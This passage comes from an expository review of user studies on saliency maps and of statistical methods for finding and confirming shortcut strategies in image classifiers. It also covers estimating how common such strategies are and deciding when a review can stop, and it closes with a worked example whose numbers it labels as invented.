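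*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and proposes a score for how well an explanation method can detect unknown spurious correlations. A good score would show that the explanations contain the necessary information, but a person could still miss it.

### Predicting the classifier's output

Colin and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on the number of examples. Participants completed three rounds, each time studying five new examples and then taking a test on seven new images, so they had studied five, ten and then fifteen examples when tested. They could look back at earlier examples during a test. After excluding uncooperative participants, the researchers had about 240 people for each of three tasks, with roughly 30 in each condition.

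The first task used a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the background. The second used one that separated two families of leaves laypeople cannot easily tell apart. The third used an ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and it had misclassified half the examples. The table gives the share of correct predictions without maps and with the kind of map, out of six, that had the highest average on that task.

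| Examples studied | Wolves: no maps | Wolves: Grad-CAM | Leaves: no maps | Leaves: SmoothGrad | Foxes: no maps | Foxes: gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 78% | 70% | 83% | 59% | 62% |
| 10 | 66% | 86% | 77% | 86% | 62% | 60% |
| 15 | 63% | 84% | 79% | 86% | 59% | 58% |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.)

For wolves and huskies, maps improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points after five examples, and the advantage hardly changed after that. For leaves, the advantage shrank from 13 points to 8, mainly because people without maps improved. Even so, people who had studied five leaves with maps did better than people who had studied fifteen without them. Each percentage comes from only about 210 predictions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

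A separate group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image regardless of the classifier. They did slightly worse on the wolf task than people who saw no maps, so the real maps did not help only by making people pay more attention to coloured images.

None of the six kinds of map helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a saliency map shows which parts of an image the classifier uses, but not what it responds to in them. If the maps of both species mark the ears, a person still does not know whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. In support of this, the maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just three tasks and they differed in many other ways. Standard measures of fidelity did not predict which maps would help people, so even maps with high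 fidelity scores need to be tested on people.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a more ordinary classifier, trained on 20 classes without a deliberate flaw. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training images to help them decide. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these images, missed it in three, and detected one that was not there in the other three. Half the participants also saw saliency maps of the 12 images.

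Participants who saw maps correctly predicted the network's answer 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't, and the difference was only just statistically significant. Both groups scored lower than the 71% a person would have got by answering "yes" every time, since the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs (correctly in six and falsely in four). Maps also made no difference to participants' confidence.

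People's main mistake was overestimating the network. They predicted it would be right on 67% of the photographs, but it was right on only 43%. When it missed an animal, they predicted the miss only 37% of the time (44% according to the paper's conclusion). Maps help little here, because they have almost nothing to mark when a network detects no evidence of, for example, a horse.

The maps did change what people noticed. Features that a map can mark, such as ears and legs, made up 84% of the features mentioned by participants who saw maps, compared with 55% for those who didn't. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from properties of the whole image, such as brightness and contrast. A reviewer who looks at more maps would get more practice with features that maps can mark but might still overlook these properties.

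### Choosing a model and predicting the effect of a change

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested 43 people with some machine learning experience. In one task, participants chose which of two models was more likely to classify an image correctly. Both models were supposed to detect buses and trains, but the researchers had trained one on images of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as buses and trains. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's output. Participants studied 32 examples for each task.

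Some participants saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps, and others saw artificial "oracle" maps that the researchers had designed to be ideal. In the task of choosing between models, the oracle maps followed simple rules that revealed the right answer to participants who worked them out. For each kind of map, one group saw maps only on the examples, and another also saw them on the test questions.

| | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blurring |
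|---|---|---|
| No maps | 68% | 57% |
| SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM | 49% to 80% | 58% to 65% |
| Oracle maps | 72% to 76% | 54% to 68% |

None of the differences from the group without maps were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With about six people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect, and the results with ordinary maps ranged from much worse to much better than those without maps. The oracle map results are more informative, because even these maps did not bring people close to 100%. Participants interpreted them in many different ways and often did not discover the rules.

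People's descriptions of the models were also mixed. Five of the 12 participants with oracle maps noticed that one model mistook cars for buses or trains, as did one of the six without maps. In the blurring task, the most useful fact was that the model never changed its answer if it had found no bus or train in the original image. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this, but only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. Some of the others looked for complicated visual patterns instead. These groups are very small, but the result suggests that maps can distract people from a simple rule they could see from the predictions alone.

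### Maps that barely depend on the classifier

Some maps cannot teach people much about a classifier because they hardly depend on it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

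When the researchers randomised the classifier's layers, gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same. Two other methods were harder to judge by eye. One was integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Maps from both methods still showed the outline of a bird after many layers were randomised, although the positive and negative scores were scrambled.

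In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training labels but could not learn any real connection between images and classes. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it did for a network trained on the correct labels. Many of these maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a classifier.

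If a map shows the same outlines whatever the network has learned, a reviewer cannot recognise a strategy from it, and seeing 300 such maps is no more informative than seeing one. These maps may also be falsely reassuring, because an outline of a horse suggests that the classifier relies on the horse. In the study by Kares and colleagues, participants given guided backpropagation maps were about as satisfied as the others, and these maps scored best on four of the seven mathematical measures.

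*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of a randomisation test depends on the data and the task. When it used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both guided backpropagation and ordinary gradient maps passed. A method that fails on one network may therefore still be informative on another. The safest course is to repeat the test on the classifier under review before the reviewer studies maps for hours. The test needs only a handful of images.

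### When maps help

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of the 47 that compared showing maps with showing no explanation, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. These percentages add up to more than 100% because one study could have different results for different conditions. They do not indicate how large the effects were.

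Whether saliency maps helped people depended mostly on the task. Maps helped most consistently when people looked for biases or bugs in the classifier, and they tended to be more useful when its predictions were wrong. In two studies, they also helped people learn how a classifier told similar leaves apart. They did not help people understand why a classifier confused two similar classes, and they rarely helped people classify images themselves. This is fairly encouraging for reviewers, whose task is usually to look for flaws.

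The evidence on whether maps help people find flaws is less uniform than this summary suggests. Müller counts the 2022 experiment on unsuspected features as a benefit of maps, because people with maps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier. Adebayo and colleagues, who ran the experiment, concluded that the maps were ineffective, because people did not clearly reject the biased classifier. Both can be right, since a small fall in the ratings may be real but too weak for a reviewer to rely on.

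Maps can also make people stop too early. In one of the studies Müller reviewed, AI developers found an apparent problem in a few examples and then did not look for others. If a classifier has several spurious features, a reviewer may stop looking after finding the first, long before the review budget runs out.

Maps with added information about what the classifier detects in the marked area were more helpful than ordinary maps in all the studies that tried them. Some studies added similar images from the dataset, and others added scores for named concepts. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time may therefore learn more from 20 maps with these additions than from a larger number of plain ones, although Müller's review includes no direct test of this.

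Most participants were laypeople, and only about 6% of the studies involved AI experts. Experts may need fewer maps because they know which flaws are common, but there is little evidence either way.

### What is known about the number of examples

Of these experiments, only the one by Colin and colleagues measured how people's understanding of an image classifier changed with the number of maps. Its results suggest that five to ten examples can be enough when there are two classes and one main strategy. It tested no more than 15 examples, and none of the classifiers had a known rare strategy for people to find. The same people took all three tests, so practice and differences in difficulty between the tests may have affected the results.

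The other studies fixed the number at three photographs per class, four per task, ten, 12 per question or 32. They also used different classifiers and tasks, so comparing their results does not show whether 32 examples are better than ten. Im and colleagues think that people may need more than 32 to draw firm conclusions. But in pilot studies, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that people who had too many examples tended to look at only a random subset, so the team settled on 12 as a compromise.

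Even less is known about which maps to show. Ribeiro and colleagues compared selected explanations with random ones in their crowd trials, but only for text. In 2020 Alqaraawi and colleagues found just two papers that proposed a way to choose saliency maps. They called for research on how the choice affects what people conclude. None of the experiments with image classifiers described here compared random maps with prototypes, groups of similar maps, or maps selected for coverage.

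Researchers could feasibly give people 5, 20 or 80 maps, chosen either at random or by a selection method, and then test them on new images that include a rare flaw. In the experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With that much variation, the new experiment would need about 60 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.6 points, the size of the effect Alqaraawi and colleagues found. The six groups would need about 360 participants in total, less than a third of the number that Colin and colleagues recruited.

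## Confirming a strategy, estimating its frequency and deciding when to stop

People often misread saliency maps, so a reviewer who suspects a strategy needs a test that does not depend on reading more of them. The reviewer can run an intervention, which means changing the suspected feature, leaving the rest of the sample alone, and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. If the strategy is real, the reviewer then has to estimate how often the classifier uses it and decide whether to keep looking for others.

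### Testing by intervention

A feature can correlate with a label in the data without the classifier using it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied this in *UNMASK* using MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is much more common in contradictions (odds ratio 2.86), but that does not show that a classifier trained on MNLI relies on it.

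Ravuru and Srivastava began with pairs in which a feature pointed to the wrong label. If the classifier predicted that label more often when the feature was present than when it was absent, they had a language model remove the feature with as few changes as possible. A program confirmed that the feature was gone, and another language model checked that the meaning was the same. They concluded that the classifier used a feature only if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than a set minimum and a statistical test ruled out chance. Of ten features, a classifier called BERT used nine, while RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, used six. In sentiment classifiers, none of the correlated features passed the test.

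For an image classifier, the reviewer can make two edited copies of each image $x_i$. One copy lacks the suspected feature. The control copy lacks an equally large patch that should not matter, with the hole filled in the same way. If $f$ is the classifier's probability for the class, the effect in one image is

$$D_i=f(x_i^{\text{control}})-f(x_i^{\text{removed}})$$

The comparison with the control cancels the part of the drop that any edit of that size would cause. For $n$ images with mean effect $\bar D$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95% confidence interval is

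$$\bar D\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $t$ is about 2 unless $n$ is very small. An 80% chance of detecting an average effect of $\delta$ takes about $7.85\,(s/\delta)^2$ images. If $s$ is 0.25 and the smallest effect of interest is 0.1, that is about 50.

Removing a feature may not change the prediction even when the classifier uses that feature, because the rest of the image may be enough for the same prediction. The reviewer should therefore also insert the feature into images of other classes and count how many predictions change. A scrambled version of the feature, pasted in the same place, can serve as the control.

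The test is more convincing if it also confirms a detail suggested by the maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues' aeroplane maps had marked mainly the top and bottom borders. The researchers then added plain borders to about 4,700 photographs that contained no aeroplanes. The borders raised the aeroplane score more at the top and bottom of wide photographs than at the sides of upright ones.

An intervention can also indicate that a classifier does not rely on a suspected feature. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) compares classifiers' performance on recordings with and without a background sound that had accompanied the target sound in training. For four pairs of sounds, such as birds and wind, the classifiers did worse without the background. For dogs and clocks, the difference was not significant, so that classifier had apparently not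 learned the shortcut.

The reviewer should decide what counts as confirmation before running the test. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) set its criteria in advance for a system that finds and tests shortcuts in image classifiers. The system had to confirm the true shortcut on at least four of five datasets, and at least half of the features it confirmed had to be correct. It failed under a strict rule for what counted as a match and passed under a lenient one, so a team that chose the rule afterwards could have reported either result. Testing more suspicions also produces more false confirmations. A reviewer who tests 20 harmless features at the 5% level will confirm one of them on average.

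### The trouble with edited images

A drop in the score may mean that the classifier needed the missing feature, or only that the edited image looks unlike its training data. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) raises this objection to tests that delete important pixels. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) found that masking 40% of an image was enough to move the classifier's internal representation of it far from those of normal images. Removing a small source tag should distort the image less than removing a whole background.

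What replaces a removed region can change the result. In *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018), most classifiers failed when the regions marked by one method were cut out of the images, but accuracy rose sharply when the holes were filled with plausible image content. Singla and Feizi used noise instead of holes, and accuracy fell by anywhere from 7.7 percentage points for a feature of the class "desk" to 46.2 for one of "wok". On their drake photographs, noise over parts of the bird had lowered accuracy by up to 4.6 points, so a drop of 7.7 points is hard to interpret without a control for the same class.

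Edits can also remove more than the reviewer intended. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) tested whether a classifier for blond hair counted shirt collars as evidence against the class. Covering the lower part of each photograph with a picture of a wall helped the classifier recognise blond people in neckties, as expected. But the classifier did worse on people in hats, probably because the wall also hid the hair below the hat.

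Unedited photographs that contain only the spurious feature, such as the bird feeder photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues collected, avoid these problems but take longer to find. If only editing is practical, the reviewer can try two or three kinds of filling and accept the result only if the effect is larger than in the control with each of them.

### Estimating how common the strategy is

A reviewer needs a random sample to estimate how common a strategy is, because selecting maps for variety distorts the proportions. For example, if the reviewer looks at five maps from each of six groups, a group that makes up 2% of the class supplies 17% of the maps.

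If $x$ of $n$ random maps show the strategy, the exact 95% interval for its true share runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$\Pr(X\ge x\mid p_L)=0.025,\qquad \Pr(X\le x\mid p_U)=0.025$$

and $X$ is the number of sightings in $n$ draws. Three sightings in 100 maps give an interval from 0.6% to 8.5%. Many textbooks use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, but Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, point to medical research showing that it can fail for rare events.

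The groups are still useful if the reviewer draws a random sample within each one. Let group $h$ contain $N_h$ of the $N$ samples, and let $\hat p_h$ be the share of its $n_h$ sampled maps that show the strategy. The stratified estimate weights each group by its size:

$$\hat p=\sum_h\frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h$$

Its estimated variance is

$$\sum_h\left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h-1}$$

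If the reviewer has seen every item in a group, the middle factor is zero because nothing about that group remains uncertain. Groups that do not match real strategies make the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average as long as the software forms the groups before the reviewer draws the sample.

Researchers already use this method to check classifiers, though usually to estimate accuracy. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) derives the variance of that estimate, and *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) uses the method to estimate the prevalence of content on online platforms. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports that stratified sampling can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. It also describes Neyman allocation, which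 takes more samples from groups that are large or mixed. A reviewer following it would look at few maps from a group in which every map looks the same.

### When to stop

The easiest stopping rule to justify is to fix the number of maps in advance. The reviewer decides how rare a strategy can be and still matter, uses the miss-probability formula to calculate how many random maps to review, and stops at that number whatever the maps show. Lawyers face a similar decision when they search large collections of documents for evidence. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) notes that the stopping rules with a formal guarantee all use a random sample.

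Such guarantees can require a lot of reviewing. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives the example of estimating what share of the relevant documents a search has found, which may require a random sample containing roughly 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, a person would have to read about 38,500 documents to find that many. A reviewer who wants to know what share of the affected images a grouping method caught has the same problem.

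#### A run with nothing new

Many people would stop after a long run of maps that show nothing new. If a reviewer lists the known strategies and then draws $m$ random maps that all fit the list, the rule of three puts the combined share of all other strategies at no more than about $3/m$.

This holds only for one run whose start the reviewer chose in advance. A reviewer who keeps going until a clean run of $m$ maps turns up starts a new run after every discovery, and each one could be clean by chance. If the unseen share is still $3/m$ after each of ten discoveries, the probability of stopping too early after one of them is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. It is safer to finish the search first and then draw a separate random sample of fixed size.

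The time since the last discovery is also a noisy signal. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran a program that feeds random inputs to other software to find faults. After 12 hours, the program had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path through the software, although a better estimate put the expected wait for a new path at about a minute and a half. After 24 hours, it had found a new path just 31 seconds earlier, but the expected wait for the next one had grown to 15 minutes.

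#### The Good-Turing estimate

Böhme's better estimate came from a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of samples whose strategy has not yet appeared is

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of strategies seen exactly once in $n$ random maps. If six strategies appear once each in 300 maps, the estimate is 2%.

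To see why this works, let $p_s$ be the share of strategy $s$. It appears exactly once with probability $np_s(1-p_s)^{n-1}$ and not at all with probability $(1-p_s)^n$. Adding up over all strategies, the expected estimate and the expected unseen share are

$$\mathbb E[\hat U]=\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)^{n-1},\qquad \mathbb E[U]=\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)^n$$

The two sums are nearly equal, and the first is slightly larger. On average, the estimate therefore errs on the side of caution.

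In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) recommend the estimate for deciding when to release software and call it a conservative upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true unseen share averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true share in only 53% of the runs. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that a rule based on the estimate alone may stop too early when the sample is small.

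A bound that holds with 95% confidence for any set of strategies is much weaker. *The Voice of Optimization* (2018), which uses the estimate to look for unseen solution strategies in optimisation problems, gives the bound

$$U<\hat U+(2\sqrt2+\sqrt3)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\beta)}{n}}$$

with confidence $1-\beta$. For 300 maps and $\beta=0.05$, the second term is 53 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 34,000 maps, which a computer can process but a person cannot review. For a human reviewer, the Good-Turing estimate is useful for tracking progress, but a fixed random check gives a firmer limit.

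Colombi and colleagues point out that an unseen share of 1% could be one fairly common strategy or a great many very rare ones. They therefore bound the most common unseen category. If there are $M$ possible categories, none that is still unseen has a share above about

$$\frac{\ln(M/\alpha)}{n}$$

with confidence $1-\alpha$. They also give bounds for an unknown number of categories, and a follow-up, *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (2026), extends the resulting stopping rules. In their tests, rules based on the total unseen share could stop too early or demand far more sampling when errors had created artificial rare categories. A reviewer makes the same kind of error by giving one strategy two names, so it is worth merging duplicates before counting.

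When one map can show several strategies, a reviewer can also use the stopping rule proposed in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019), which is to stop when the expected benefit of new discoveries from the next sample no longer justifies the effort of looking at it.

### A complete review with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented, except the reading time of 22 seconds per item. A classifier sorts 10,000 images into ten classes of 1,000. Software computes a saliency map for every image and sorts the maps of each class into six groups. The reviewer looks at three central and two border maps from each of the 60 groups, or 300 in total. In one group of 20 tractor photographs, all five maps reviewed highlight a date stamp in the corner.

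The reviewer then checks 59 random maps from each class, a number fixed in advance, and finds no other suspicious strategy. By chance, none of the 59 tractor maps comes from the group with the stamp, and none shows a stamp.

For the intervention test, the reviewer checks the rest of the group and finds stamps on 18 of its 20 photographs. Removing the stamp lowers the probability of "tractor" by 0.31 on average, while removing an equally large patch from another corner lowers it by 0.04. The mean effect is 0.27 (standard deviation 0.25, 95% interval 0.15 to 0.39). Software also pastes the stamp onto 200 random images from the other classes, and the classifier's label changes to "tractor" for 46 of them. A scrambled stamp changes the label for two others. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% interval 16 to 28), so the classifier does use the stamp.

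To estimate the frequency, the reviewer adds 141 random maps from the other 980 tractor photographs to the 59 from the check. One of these 200 maps marks a stamp. The stratified estimate is

$$\hat p=0.02\times\frac{18}{20}+0.98\times\frac{1}{200}=2.3\%$$

The variance formula and the normal distribution give an interval from 1.4% to 3.1%. The lower end is impossible, because the reviewer has seen 19 stamped photographs, 1.9% of the class. An exact interval for the other 980 photographs instead gives a share between 1.9% and about 4.5% of the class.

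With random review alone, a person would have to review 129 maps per class for a 95% chance of seeing a strategy with a 2.3% share. The table compares the two approaches and includes two hours for preparing the edits.

| Stage | Grouped review: items | Hours | Random review alone: items | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps from groups | 300 | 1.8 | – | – |
| Random maps from every class | 590 | 3.6 | 1,290 | 7.9 |
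| Intervention test (edited images checked) | 100 | 2.6 | 100 | 2.6 |
| Extra maps for the frequency | 156 | 1.0 | 91 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1,146 | 9.0 | 1,481 | 11.1 |

Grouping saves about two hours and provides more stamped photographs for the removal test. In the random review, the stamp would appear in only about three of 129 tractor maps. The estimate of the stamp's frequency would also be less precise, with an interval from 0.7% to 5.2% for five sightings in 220 maps.

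The saving depends on the stamped photographs forming a group. If they had been scattered among the other groups, there would have been a 25% chance that none appeared among the 59 random tractor maps. The random review would also probably reveal any visible strategy used for at least 2.3% of a class, while the random check in the grouped review offers the same assurance only for strategies used for at least 5%. To extend that assurance to strategies used for at least 1% of any class, either approach would need 299 random maps per class, which would take about 18 hours to review.

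### What to report and what to repeat

Readers can judge a review only if they know how the reviewer searched. For the invented example, the report should state the following:

- The reviewer examined one named version of the classifier and dataset, using a named method for the maps and the groups.
- The reviewer chose 300 maps from groups and 590 at random, 59 per class, and later looked at 156 more tractor maps. One person did all the reading.
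- The classifier uses a date stamp as evidence for "tractor". The report gives the results of both interventions with their controls, the estimated share of 2.3% with its interval, and any suspicions that failed the test.
- A strategy that the reviewer would recognise on every map could still govern up to 5% of any one class. For a limit that holds for all ten classes at once, the formula of Colombi and colleagues gives about 9%. All unseen strategies together could govern up to 0.5% of the dataset.

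These limits double if the reviewer recognises a strategy on only half of its maps.

A new version of the classifier needs a new review, even if the data are the same. BERT and RoBERTa learned different shortcuts from the same sentence pairs, and retraining a classifier to ignore the stamp could lead it to rely on something else. Software can run the new version on the existing edited images in minutes to test whether the stamp still affects its predictions, but the maps, the groups and the random check describe the old version and have to be redone.

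If only the data change, the intervention results still apply to images like those tested, but the frequency estimate and the limits on unseen strategies do not. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas likewise treat each estimate as valid only for the state in which they computed it. When new images join the old ones, the reviewer can draw a random sample from the additions alone and combine the two estimates, weighting each by the size of its set. New kinds of images need particular care. In one dataset used in *Peel, Don't Whack*, the classifier made almost no errors on the images available for finding shortcuts, but the test images came from locations absent from that set, so no number of maps from the old locations could have shown how the classifier would behave in the new ones.
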